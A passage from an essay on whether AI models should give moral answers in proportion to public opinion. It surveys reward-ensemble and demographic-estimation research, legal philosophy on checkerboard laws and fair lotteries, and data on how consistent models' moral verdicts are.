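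Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough, however large the population. A simple version of the argument works like an opinion poll. Suppose we pick k raters at random and represent each one's preferences with a reward function weighted 1/k. If a share p of all raters prefers the first reply, the sample's share will miss p by an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). At least one ensemble must do as well as the average, so some ensemble of 25 reward functions has a squared error of at most 0.01, equivalent to missing each share by ten percentage points. With 100, the error is at most equivalent to five points.

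The proof shows that a small ensemble exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build one, because the raters' preferences can't be observed directly. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the true share is known for every pair of responses. No efficient method can therefore do it in general unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Instead, they approximate such an ensemble by training one reward model, training the next on the errors that remain, reweighting the mixture, and repeating. In their experiments, the resulting ensembles came closer to the raters' shares than any single reward function could.

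When a question has more than two possible answers, an ensemble can have perfect pairwise calibration and still give the answers in the wrong proportions. The two towns described earlier have identical pairwise comparisons, but a third of Town A ranks schools first and nobody in Town B does. An ensemble that copies Town A's three groups is therefore perfectly calibrated for Town B too, but it would answer "schools" a third of the time there. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same comparisons, and they aim only to find some ensemble that fits.

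The definition also averages over replies that the starting model tends to write. If that model rarely writes replies defending the minority's position, comparisons involving such replies barely affect the score, so an ensemble can get them wrong and still look well calibrated.

### Building a population from its groups

Most questions that users ask have no survey to train on. *Demographic Pluralism*, a paper from September 2026, describes a way to estimate opinion without one. Given a question and a country, a language model selects the characteristics that seem relevant. It always includes age and gender, and adds education, religion or ethnicity as needed. Software uses public statistics to combine these characteristics into groups, and the model discards the implausible groups. For each remaining group, a model invents a typical member and several perspectives that people in the group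 might have. Another model then estimates how somebody with each perspective would answer, and the software averages the results.

The researchers tested the method with four open models of up to 14 billion parameters. On GlobalOpinionQA, its average Jensen–Shannon distance was between 0.27 and 0.29. Simply asking the models to answer for the country gave 0.32 to 0.42. An earlier method called Modular Pluralism, which averages the answers of models trained on different communities' writing, gave 0.33 to 0.36. In a test with one of the models, generating only one perspective for each group instead of several raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31 on the questions for which the researchers had individual survey records.

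These are real improvements, but a distance of 0.27 to 0.29 is still large. It is about as far as an even three-way split is from 60/30/10, or further if the researchers used natural logarithms. The comparison with simpler methods may also overstate the new method's advantage, because the researchers took the models' answers at a temperature of 0.1. That setting turns a 60/40 leaning into 98/2, so a single prompt nearly always yields the same answer, whereas averaging over dozens of perspectives recovers some of the spread.

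Training on survey shares gave less predictable results. On new questions, it left Mistral-7B 0.217 from the target, closer than the demographic method's 0.292. But it left Qwen2.5-7B 0.539 away, about twice the demographic method's 0.270. A developer with survey data would want to try both methods.

For all four models on GlobalOpinionQA, the method worked slightly better when it gave every group the same weight than when it weighted groups by population. The researchers found that the estimates for larger groups tended to be worse, so relying on them less reduced the overall error. This is awkward for a proposal that aims to give everybody equal influence, because the best available estimate gives a small group as much weight as a large one. The population weights are also rough. If 30% of adults are over 60 and 50% are Catholic, the method assumes that 15% are Catholics over 60, which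 is wrong wherever older people are more religious.

A good overall match can also hide bad estimates for the groups inside it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps the opinions of two equally large groups, all three measures give a distance of zero for the population, but the total variation distance within each group is 0.6. *Demographic Pluralism* checked for such errors using individual survey records, which covered 79% of its groups. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for the groups, so some errors did cancel out, but far less than in the swapped example.

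A model can get the national shares right while swapping the opinions of two groups. If the assistant draws every user's answer from those national shares, the swap doesn't affect what users read. It matters when the developer matches answers to each user's region or religion, or when the model picks up such details from the conversation and adjusts its answers by itself. Each group could then be reading mostly the other's opinions.

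### Describing the shares and drawing from them

The demographic method estimates public opinion, but a model that can estimate opinion won't necessarily answer in proportion to it. Meister and colleagues measured this gap on survey questions and people's interest in 235 books. They had models express the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women in three ways: as stated percentages, as 30 simulated answers written in a row, and as the probabilities the model gave to each option. The table shows the average total variation distance.

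| | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Even split between the options | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Some of the gap between the first two columns is due to chance, since 30 draws from the true shares would be off by 0.115 on average. Chance does not explain the last column. An assistant that sampled its answers to these questions from its own probabilities would have been further from public opinion than one that picked options at random.

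The last column is also the closest to what users would experience, because an assistant talking to 30 people in separate conversations can't base its answer to one person on what it told the others. A model that writes 30 answers in a row can adjust later answers based on earlier ones, for example by switching to something else after writing "A" twenty times.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the gap again with a later model, GPT-4o-mini. They took 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they asked the model once to state the distribution of answers and 20 times to reply as one member of the group. The stated distribution was closer to the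 real one than the 20 replies were in 77% of cases. The replies varied much less than the real answers did. On average, their standard deviation was 0.42 below the human figure, compared with 0.04 above it for the stated distributions. The model's training data may have included summaries of the survey, which could have helped it state the distribution.

The remedy from the first section, having ordinary software draw answers from the model's stated shares, avoids the model's poor sampling but leaves the error in its estimate of those shares. At a total variation distance of 0.23, about 230 of every 1,000 replies would have to change for the shares to be right. A poll of 1,000 people on a question split 60/30/10 would be off by about 16 replies per 1,000. People who guessed other groups' opinions did slightly worse than the best models on the questions both attempted, but Meister and colleagues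 remark that nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

### From multiple choice to conversation

None of these experiments tested whether a deployed assistant, in ordinary conversation, gives each opinion as often as the public holds it. Meister and colleagues say they avoided free text because models often refuse to discuss controversial questions, nobody has established how users naturally ask for opinions, and judging long replies is expensive and unreliable. They also cite research in which models expressed different opinions in free text than in multiple-choice answers.

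Researchers could test this directly by asking the assistant whether eating meat is wrong in several hundred fresh conversations, sorting the replies by position, and comparing the totals with a survey. This would be laborious, because they would need about 900 replies to measure a 10% share to within two percentage points, and would have to repeat the test for other wordings. A model that splits 60/30/10 when someone asks "Is it wrong to eat meat?" may split quite differently when someone asks whether to feel bad about a steak. Sorting the replies can also introduce errors, as Kim and colleagues found when they used GPT-4.1 to classify much simpler ones.

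Many replies wouldn't fit any of the three categories. Assistants that follow OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules will usually describe several views and take no side, so a researcher would first have to decide whether such a reply counts as a third of each answer, as a fourth answer, or not at all. Training on survey letters might not change this, since the replies Jo's model gave about the death penalty were the same after training as before.

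Matching a population is technically easier than these results might suggest when pollsters have already asked the question. A developer can take the shares from the poll and have ordinary software draw the answer, so the model doesn't need to know the shares or be good at random choices. It only has to recognise that a user is asking the polled question, and then argue for the answer it receives without hedging or slipping back into its usual view. This is steerable pluralism, and the experiments here provide little evidence of how reliably models can do it over a long conversation. Most of what people ask has never been polled, and for those questions the developer would have to rely on a model's estimate of the shares. Even with the best estimates in these tests, around a fifth of users would have needed a different answer for the shares to match the population's.

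## Whether a moral answer may be drawn by lot

Many people would object to settling a moral question by drawing lots, even if a developer solved the technical problems and made an assistant's answers match public opinion exactly.

Imagine two strangers who each promised a dying father never to sell the family farm. Each now needs the money and asks the assistant whether selling would be wrong. In a survey, 60% of respondents said it would be and 40% said it wouldn't, so the assistant picks its answers at random in those proportions. It tells one of them that selling would be wrong and the other that it wouldn't.

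The objection is that an adviser should give two people opposite moral answers only if something about them or their situations explains the difference. If one father had changed his mind before he died, an adviser would have a good reason to answer his child differently. But here the facts and the wording are the same, and the two replies differ only because of a random number. With a 60/40 split, sampling gives opposite answers to 48% of the pairs of users who ask the same question. The objection applies even if both answers are reasonable and neither user ever sees the assistant contradict itself.

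A defender of sampling can reply that the assistant treated both people equally, since each had a 60% chance of being told that selling would be wrong. The dispute is then whether equal chances are enough when the two people get different answers. Legal philosophers have argued about nearly the same question since the 1980s.

### Checkerboard laws

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin imagined a community evenly divided over abortion that passes a law forbidding it only to women born in odd-numbered years. He called such laws "checkerboard" statutes. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) sets out Dworkin's argument, in which he concedes a good deal to the law's supporters.

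Dworkin thought the law was fair, in that it gave each group a roughly equal share of control over what the legislature decided. He didn't think justice ruled it out either. Whether people consider abortion or a ban on it a grave wrong, they would see fewer wrongs under this law than if the other side got everything it wanted. Only a lasting majority, which could expect to win most votes outright, could object on grounds of justice. On this view even the use of birth years isn't arbitrary, because it reduces the number of injustices.

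Yet most people would reject the law. According to Besson (2003), in *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*, Dworkin himself ranked it below both alternatives, so he would rather have lost outright than compromised. He concluded that a further value must be involved, which he called integrity, meaning that a government should act on one coherent set of principles towards everybody. To forbid an abortion to a woman born in 1991, the state must hold that the life of the fetus outweighs her choice, but it must deny this to allow an abortion to a woman born in 1990.

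This can happen without any legislator acting badly. Besson describes a mechanical legislature that Dworkin imagined, in which nobody votes for a compromise, but the procedure gives each view a share of the law in proportion to its votes. Proportional sampling closely resembles that procedure, and each step of the argument applies to it too.

| Step in the argument | Abortion law by birth year | Farm question under proportional sampling |
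|---|---|---|
| Opinion is divided. | Half would allow abortion and half would forbid it. | 60% think selling is wrong and 40% don't. |
| Each side gets its share. | Women born in even years may have an abortion, and women born in odd years may not. | Of 1,000 users, about 600 read that selling is wrong and about 400 that it isn't. |
| Each side prefers this to total defeat. | Each side prevents some of what it considers injustice. | Each side keeps some users from reading what it considers a mistake. |
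| Something irrelevant decides who gets what. | A birth year | A random number |
| No single moral view supports both results. | The fetus's life both does and doesn't outweigh the woman's choice. | The promise both does and doesn't bind the child who made it. |

The random number is better than the birth year in one respect, because it gives everybody the same odds, whereas the birth-year rule disadvantages a woman born in 1991 for life. But Dworkin's objection would still apply, because a state that tossed a coin for each woman would also need contradictory principles to justify the results.

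Westmoreland argues against Dworkin that if a state's whole idea of justice is to keep the number of injustices as low as possible, then a single principle supports the checkerboard law, and the law doesn't violate integrity. A defender of proportional sampling can likewise say that both replies about the farm follow from one principle, that every view should appear in proportion to its support.

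Westmoreland thinks justice is enough to condemn checkerboard laws, without appealing to integrity. He argues that a state that only tried to minimize the number of injustices would sometimes have to convict an innocent person to prevent more injustices elsewhere, and people have rights against being used in this way. A bad answer drawn by lot does far less harm than a wrongful conviction, but the reasoning behind it is similar. The system tells one user that she may sell the farm because about 400 in every 1,000 users must get that answer, and her own situation plays no part in the choice.

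Some of Besson's four arguments against compromises of this kind don't apply to sampling. One is that a compromise may be unworkable, as with a law that counts a fetus as half a person. Another is that it may combine concepts that make no sense together. Sampling avoids both problems because each reply states one complete view that somebody holds.

Besson's argument from conscience applies better. Dworkin designed his mechanical legislature so that nobody would have to vote against their own convictions. Besson replies that members who knowingly take part in the procedure already act against their conscience. Similarly, a developer who is convinced that promises to the dead aren't binding would, by sampling answers, arrange for 600 of every 1,000 users to read that they are.

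### A law binds people and a reply advises them

A woman who breaks Dworkin's law could go to prison, but a user who dislikes a reply can ignore it. Besson's case for integrity depends partly on this feature of law. She argues that citizens see themselves as authoring the laws made in their name, and that they can't author rules that contradict each other in principle, but nobody thinks that users author an assistant's replies.

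People also tolerate contradictory advice elsewhere. Newspapers print columnists who disagree, and libraries lend books on both sides of a question. If our two strangers had consulted two priests and received opposite answers, neither would have been wronged. But each priest would have believed the answer he gave, and each stranger would have known whose opinion it was. An assistant that draws its answers by lot is more like a single priest who rolls dice to decide what to tell each parishioner.

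Besson also relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which the law can claim authority over people only if they are likely to do better, at least in some cases, by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Advice has to meet a similar test, even though nobody has to obey it. An answer drawn by lot does badly on this test, because a user who had seen the survey could roll a ten-sided die and get equally good guidance.

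So the absence of coercion makes the unequal treatment less serious, but doesn't justify it. The objection applies in full when a model makes decisions about people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, mention that models already do content moderation. If a random draw led a model to remove one of two identical posts as immoral, the person who wrote it would have much the same complaint as the woman born in 1991.

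### When an arbitrary line has a good reason behind it

Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, agrees that checkerboard laws are bad, but offers a simpler explanation. A law that treats people differently needs a good reason to do so, and there is no good reason to make the right to an abortion depend on a birthday.

He doesn't object to every arbitrary line. A person born the day before the cut-off for voting is no wiser than one born the day after, but an election needs a cut-off, so there is a good reason to have an arbitrary one.

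Marmor's test is more useful here than Dworkin's because it lets us ask whether there is a good reason to hold a draw, even though nothing justifies which user gets which answer. The argument from scale may provide one. If a developer wants to avoid pushing millions of people towards one opinion, different users have to read different answers, and it doesn't matter who reads which. Medical researchers reason similarly when they assign similar patients to different treatments at random. Which patient gets the new drug is arbitrary, but the trial can't work without the split. Unlike those patients, however, a user who has never heard of proportional sampling hasn't agreed to take part.

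The comparison with an election also fails whenever an assistant has room to set out both views, because the assistant then doesn't need to pick one at random, whereas an election must have a cut-off.

Marmor's second argument looks more helpful to proportional sampling. He thinks a liberal state shouldn't aim to express a single moral view, because its citizens reasonably hold conflicting ones, and perfectly coherent law would mean that one of those views had prevailed on every issue. Real democracies produce incoherent law for respectable reasons. They divide power between bodies with different aims, parties have to bargain, and a new government leaves much of the previous government's work in place out of respect for the people who voted for that government.

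This is a good argument against demanding that an assistant take the same moral outlook on every subject, but it doesn't support giving opposite answers to the same question. An environmental agency and an employment agency may pursue conflicting aims, but each can still apply its own rules to everyone alike. Marmor defends disagreement between laws, and he still rejects a law that sorts women by birthday.

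### Drawing once for everybody

May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, argues that moral disagreement is not in itself a reason to compromise. On his view, there may be practical reasons to compromise, such as political stability, but opponents' sincerity and reasonableness are not a principled reason to do so.

Andersen, in *What does morality require when we disagree?*, replies that we do have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we think mistaken. If so, disagreement can change which political position is right, all things considered, and could justify compromise in the same way. He treats coin flips as the same kind of procedure as voting, compromise and delegation to experts. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* also defends the possibility of principled compromise against May.

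These are arguments about policies that people have to share. If a country tossed one coin to decide its abortion law, the law would treat every woman alike. Dworkin objected to internal compromise, in which the scheme of justice is itself a mixture, but he did not object in principle to what he called external compromise, which is about whose scheme to adopt. Besson makes the related point that a democratic vote can select one of the competing views without blending them.

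A developer could follow this model by drawing once, picking an answer to the farm question with odds of 60 to 40 and giving it to everyone. Each view would have a chance in proportion to its support, and the two strangers would read the same answer. But all 1,000 users would also read that answer, so the variety that proportional sampling was meant to produce would be lost, and there would be a 40% chance that the answer was the minority's.

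If everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer, that answer makes up 100% of the replies. An assistant that gives one answer per reply therefore can't both match a divided public and treat like questions alike, and better training won't change this. A defender of proportional sampling has to argue that proportionality matters more than treating like questions alike.

One argument for proportional sampling appeals to respect. Besson discusses the philosopher George Sher, who thinks that compromising with thoughtful opponents acknowledges our own fallibility and respects them as moral agents. She replies that a halfway position may be one that nobody on either side holds, in which case adopting it doesn't respect anyone's view. Her objection would apply to a reply that called the sale "40% acceptable", but not to proportional sampling, because each reply drawn represents a view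 that many people hold.

It's less clear that giving every opinion equal weight is the right way to show respect. Spang proposes in *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate* that people who have more at stake in a moral disagreement should concede less. For example, deaf adults have far more at stake than most survey respondents in the question of whether hearing parents may refuse a cochlear implant for a deaf child. But deaf adults are a small part of the public, and under proportional sampling their opinions would count no more than anyone else's.

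### Fair lotteries and equal claims

People accept lotteries in some serious matters. If two patients need the same kidney and are alike in every relevant way, tossing a coin seems fairer than letting a doctor pick a favourite. John Broome gave an influential explanation in "Fairness" (1990). He distinguishes claims, which are reasons owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person something. On his account, fairness requires that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. When a good is indivisible, a lottery is next best, because it gives each person a chance in proportion to their claim. The two patients each get a 50% chance. If one patient's claim were twice as strong, fairness would require chances of two thirds and one third.

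Critics object that nobody can calculate such weights. That is less of a problem for proportional sampling, which, like random dictatorship, gives each member of the public the same chance of supplying the answer. Everyone's claim would presumably be equal, so nobody would have to judge how strong each one is.

It's doubtful that people have any claim to having their opinions repeated by an AI model. A patient who loses a coin toss for a kidney goes without one, whereas someone who thinks selling the farm is wrong loses very little when a stranger reads the opposite answer. Freedom of speech entitles people to state their opinion, but it doesn't normally entitle them to have others repeat it. The claim would be stronger if one assistant dominated public discussion. Many countries give political parties free broadcasting time before elections, which suggests that people can have a claim to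 a share of an important channel. But the parties speak in their own names and a viewer can watch all of them, whereas a sampled answer gives the user one view without saying whose it is.

Even if people did have such claims, Broome's theory wouldn't favour a lottery over the other designs. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that equal treatment of people with equal claims is perfectly fair even if none of them gets anything. An assistant that takes no side endorses nobody's opinion, so it treats everyone equally and therefore fairly.

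Some readers will think this shows that something is wrong with the theory. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for making fairness only a matter of how people do relative to one another, and for denying that fairness itself requires satisfying claims. If we accept the criticism, silence looks less fair, but a reply that sets out both views then does better than a draw, because it gives something to everyone who has a claim. A lottery is only a substitute for dividing a good that can't be divided, and a reply with enough room can be divided between the views.

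The users are more plausible claimants, since they are the ones asking for help. Our two strangers have equal claims to good advice. Unlike kidneys, though, advice isn't scarce. The assistant can give both of them a careful answer, so there is nothing to allocate by lot. If the most careful answer is that the arguments are evenly balanced, it can tell them both that.

### A verdict without a reason behind it

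The objection from sincerity would apply even if an assistant had only one user. When an adviser says that selling the farm would be wrong, the listener assumes that something about the case led the adviser to that conclusion. Under proportional sampling, a random draw picks the conclusion and the model then finds arguments for it. With a different draw, it would have argued just as fluently for the opposite. The reader will therefore misjudge how much weight the reply deserves, whether or not a language model can believe anything.

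Suppose people answer a certain kind of moral question correctly 60% of the time. An undecided reader who hears one randomly chosen person's verdict should then go from 50% to 60% confidence in it. An answer drawn in proportion to public opinion deserves no more weight than that, and a reader who already knows how the public divides should give it none. But a reader who thinks the assistant has weighed the case may become much more confident, so an undisclosed draw has the most influence on people who misunderstand where the answer came from.

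Drawing an answer by lot can also ignore the details of a case. If one of the strangers adds that her father had told a neighbour he regretted asking for the promise, a good adviser would take this into account, but the odds in a draw based on a survey about promises to the dead would not change. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out and weigh the morally relevant facts "moral sensitivity". A developer could preserve some of it by drawing a general moral outlook and letting the model apply it to the facts, though the choice of outlook would still be random.

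Common tests of models may not reveal the problem. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, while only 33 asked for a justification. A drawn answer can look good on either kind of test, because the model can write a respectable justification for whichever verdict is drawn. Consistency checks are more revealing, and 28 of the papers tested whether models judge consistently across similar scenarios or repeated questions. A proportional model would fail such a check on contested questions by design.

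### Whether telling the user helps

An obvious remedy is to tell users about the draw. Three replies to the question about the farm could all follow from the same random number.

The first is "Yes, it would be wrong. You gave your father your word, and his death doesn't release you from it." It's short and clear, and the reader can't tell that it was drawn by lot.

The second reply is "I picked this answer at random, with odds that match a survey of the public. The answer I drew is that selling would be wrong." This is honest, and the reader can give the verdict as little weight as it deserves. But the verdict is almost useless, and an assistant that knows the odds could have stated them instead. The reply might suit somebody who has heard all the arguments, can't decide, and wants a nudge.

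Telling readers that an answer was drawn by lot also removes much of the reason for drawing it. Proportional answers were supposed to keep a persuasive assistant from shifting public opinion, but if readers ignore an answer because they know it was random, the assistant isn't swaying anyone. The two strangers would still get opposite verdicts, but neither would probably decide whether to sell a farm based on the verdict.

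The third reply is "People who think selling would be wrong say that a promise still binds after a death, because the only person who could have released you from it is gone." This reply is useful to the reader because choosing an argument by lot doesn't change how good it is. The reply isn't insincere either. Debating societies assign sides by coin toss, and nobody accuses the speakers of lying, because the audience knows they are arguing the sides they were given.

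The third reply is honest because it attributes the view to the people who hold it. Without the words "people who think selling would be wrong say that", the same argument would be more misleading than the bare verdict, because it would read like the conclusion of somebody who has thought the matter through. Even with the attribution, the reader has heard only one side. The assistant could give the other side in one more sentence, and then it would not need to draw an answer by lot.

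A developer might instead have the model draw answers according to its own moral uncertainty. If the model were 60% confident that selling would be wrong, it would give that answer 60% of the time. The odds would be the same as before, but they would reflect how strong the reasons seem instead of how many people hold the view, and they could change when the user mentioned her father's regrets. That is an improvement if a model's stated confidence means something, but drawing is still hard to defend. If the model is right as often as its confidence implies, always giving the answer it favours would make it right 60% of the time, whereas drawing would make it right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Drawing would also sometimes give two people in the same situation opposite answers, and it would conceal the model's doubts from both. The model could instead tell each of them that it leans towards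 thinking the sale would be wrong but isn't sure.

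## Whether each user still gets a consistent adviser

Random sampling can give one person opposite answers to the same question, just as it can give two strangers opposite answers. Suppose somebody asks an assistant in March whether it is wrong to eat meat, then asks again in June in a new conversation. If the assistant draws each reply independently from a public that splits 60/30/10, the two answers will differ 54% of the time.

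Two draws agree only if both land on the same answer. For an answer with share p, that happens with probability p², so

chance that two replies differ = 1 − Σp²

On the meat question, the chance that a user who asks twice gets two different answers is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 54%. The chance of getting inconsistent answers depends on how divided the public is, and it rises quickly if the user keeps asking.

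| Public opinion | Two replies differ | Five replies aren't all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 98/2 | 4% | 10% |
| 80/20 | 32% | 67% |
| 60/30/10 | 54% | 92% |
| An even third each | 67% | 99% |

The problem is smaller within a single conversation because the model's earlier reply is part of the text it continues from. It arises mainly when people return to a subject later or ask for a second attempt.

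Contradictory answers do teach users that the question is contested, as a defender might point out, but they do so slowly. After asking about meat five times, only 31% of users would have read all three positions. A single longer reply could have given them all three the first time.

### How consistent models are now

The 54% figure needs a baseline, because no adviser is perfectly consistent. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They ran each case three times, and the verdicts differed between runs in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. These models are now old, and the temperature of 0.4 may have made their verdicts more consistent than they would be in normal use. But even at that temperature,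 a perfectly proportional model would give conflicting answers to the meat question about 27% of the time.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports similar results from asking models identical moral questions days or weeks apart. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time. Proportional sampling would therefore make assistants much less consistent than they are now, at least when a user repeats a question word for word.

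People rarely repeat themselves exactly, though. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same conflicts from a different point of view, such as the third person, 24.3% of verdicts changed. Changing how they asked for the verdict had a larger effect, with two structured ways of asking giving the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. So a user who describes a quarrel differently a second time may already get a different answer, even if answers aren't deliberately sampled.

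### Answers that don't fit together

Sampling can also produce contradictions when a user asks each question only once. Imagine that half the public thinks it is wrong to kill an animal for food and equally wrong to pay somebody else to do it, and the other half sees nothing wrong with either. Opinion then splits 50/50 on each question, and an assistant that draws its two answers separately matches the public on both.

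| Combination of answers | Share of the public | Share of users who get it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing and paying are both wrong | 50% | 25% |
| Killing is wrong, but paying for it is fine | 0% | 25% |
| Killing is fine, but paying for it is wrong | 0% | 25% |
| Neither is wrong | 50% | 25% |

Half of all users get a combination of views that nobody holds. With five such linked questions, only one user in sixteen would get a set of answers that anyone in the public would give.

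In statistics, a marginal distribution gives the shares for one question, here 50/50 for killing and 50/50 for paying. The joint distribution gives the share of people who hold each combination of answers, as in the table's second column. The marginals don't determine the joint distribution. If each question splits 50/50, the share of people who answer "wrong" to both could be anything from zero to 50%.

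The usual definition of distributional pluralism, P_M(y|x) ≈ P_H(y|x), constrains only the distribution of answers to each question separately. A model can satisfy it completely and still give most of its users a jumble of opinions. To avoid this, a developer needs to know which answers go together, but published poll results often give only the totals for each question. If two questions were in the same survey, the developer can find how their answers go together in the individual records, but if they came from different surveys, reweighting can't recover this information.

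Real people's opinions are less consistent than those in the example. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, asked 84 people several related questions about one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal, people averaged 0.29. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, since a person can disapprove of euthanasia and still want it to be legal. If 20% of the public held one of the two mixed views about killing and paying, drawing each answer separately would still give 50% of users a mixed view, a mismatch of 30 percentage points instead of 50.

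Llama 3 averaged 0.19 on the same scale, which looks more consistent than people, but Moore and colleagues compared the model's probabilities, whereas each person gave a single answer. A model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question would score a perfect 0, even though its users would read contradictory answers half the time. A good score on this kind of test therefore doesn't show that a proportional assistant would give a user consistent advice.

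Where no survey exists, a developer might ask a model to estimate public opinion, but these estimates may also be inconsistent with one another. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men average 2 on a six-point scale and women average 4, no mixture of the two can average 5. And if the "average person" stands for one population, a single ratio of men to women should explain the average ratings for every claim on a topic. Neumann and colleagues found a plausible ratio in 19 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt they tested. A developer who sampled from estimates like these could be matching a different hypothetical population on each question.

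A model that gives the majority's answer to each question can still contradict itself. Suppose a third of people think that fish feel pain and that killing any animal that feels pain is wrong, so they oppose killing fish. Another third agree that fish feel pain but see nothing wrong with killing such animals. The last third think it is wrong to kill animals that feel pain, but that fish feel no pain. Two thirds of the public then say that fish feel pain, two thirds say that killing animals that feel pain is wrong, and two thirds say that killing fish is fine. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Every user would at least read the same contradiction, so critics could point it out and the developer could correct it.

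### One answer per user

The simplest way to keep answers consistent when a user repeats a question is to sample one answer for each user and store it. A user who is told in March that eating meat isn't wrong will get the same answer in June. Across 1,000 users, the answers still split about 600/300/100, so the assistant as a whole matches public opinion.

The drawback is that about 100 unlucky users will read, every time they ask, that eating meat is always wrong, a view that nine people in ten reject. If the model drew a new answer each time, those users would probably read something else the next time they asked.

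Storing the draw also weakens Saunders's argument that a lottery spares people from losing every time, because each user now reads their own opinion either always or never. The chance that a user never reads it is the chance that two random members of the public disagree, which is again 54%. If the assistant always gave the majority's answer, only 40% of users would never read their own view. The stored lottery spreads the losses across all three groups, but it makes more people lose every time.

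Public opinion also changes, and a developer who redrew every user's answer after each new poll would bring back the inconsistency. A better method is to give each user a permanent random number between 0 and 1. Users with numbers below 0.6 read "not wrong", those between 0.6 and 0.9 read "it depends", and the rest read "always wrong". If support for "not wrong" falls to 55% and "it depends" gains the difference, the first boundary moves to 0.55 and only 5% of users see a change.

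Storing a separate draw for each question doesn't make a user's answers to linked questions consistent. Half of all users would permanently keep an impossible combination of answers about killing and paying. Using the same random number for both questions would fix that example, since every user whose number is below 0.5 would read "wrong" both times. But the developer has to match the answers across questions correctly, and opinions on many subjects don't lie along one scale. People who oppose eating meat may be divided over euthanasia, and using a single number could put them all on the same side.

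### One outlook per user

A developer could instead sample one whole outlook and use it to answer every question. The ensembles of reward models that Halpern and colleagues train make this possible, since each resulting policy can serve as one outlook. But their distributional pluralism mode draws a policy for each request, so a user who asks about killing and then about paying could still get answers from two different policies. To keep the answers consistent, the developer would have to use the same policy for that user, or at least for the conversation.

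Suppose the ensemble has two equally weighted policies, one that condemns both killing and paying and one that condemns neither. Every user then gets a combination of views that half the public holds. But a much worse ensemble, in which the first policy condemns only killing and the second condemns only paying, would meet the training target equally well. In both ensembles, half of the weight goes to "wrong" on each question. Pairwise calibration checks only this split, because it compares replies to the same prompt.

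Halpern and colleagues deliberately work without knowing which rater made which judgement, so their data don't record which opinions the same person holds on different questions. To get these combinations right, a developer would have to ask the same people many questions and keep each person's answers linked.

Even then, a handful of policies can't cover every combination of opinions. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million sets of answers, while the researchers' ensembles had eight reward models, and the gains tapered off at around six. A small ensemble would have to bundle opinions into a few packages, and a user who is randomly assigned a package with a weight of 10% would hear an unusual outlook on every subject instead of just one.

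Halpern and colleagues say the mode is especially valuable for recommendations and for creative work, such as generating stories or images. For highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer.

A developer who keeps one policy also can't assume that the model will apply it consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models to judge moral scenarios from within a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They framed each scenario in three ways, translated the replies into formal logic, and compared them in pairs. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The framings also stressed slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been reasonable.

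Training a model to be consistent can fix one kind of instability and leave another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training made a model commit firmly to its moral verdicts even when the researchers reordered the material. But when each side of a conflict told its own version, the model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. A husband and wife who each described their quarrel to such a model could both be told they were right. A stored draw wouldn't prevent this if the model adjusted it to suit each narrator.

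### Taking turns instead of drawing lots

A developer could also get proportional answers without any randomness. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) describes voting rules for a series of decisions, including one that the Swedish mathematician Phragmén proposed for elections in 1894. The rule tracks how many past decisions each voter has approved of, and favours voters who have approved of few. It guarantees, for example, that a group with 30% of the voters will approve of at least 30% of the decisions, provided its members can agree on an option every time.

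If everyone supports only their own answer to the meat question, the rule is easy to follow by hand. Each reply goes to the answer with the lowest value of

(replies it has had so far + 1) / its share of the public

If ties go to the larger group, the first ten replies are "not wrong" twice and then "it depends", repeated three times, followed by one "always wrong". The same ten then repeat, so each block of ten matches the public exactly, whereas random draws would often miss by one or two.

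But a user who asks twice gets the next answer in the sequence each time. If many other people ask in between, the chance of two different answers is again about 54%. If nobody else does, it rises to 70%, because spreading the answers evenly makes identical ones less likely to be next to each other.

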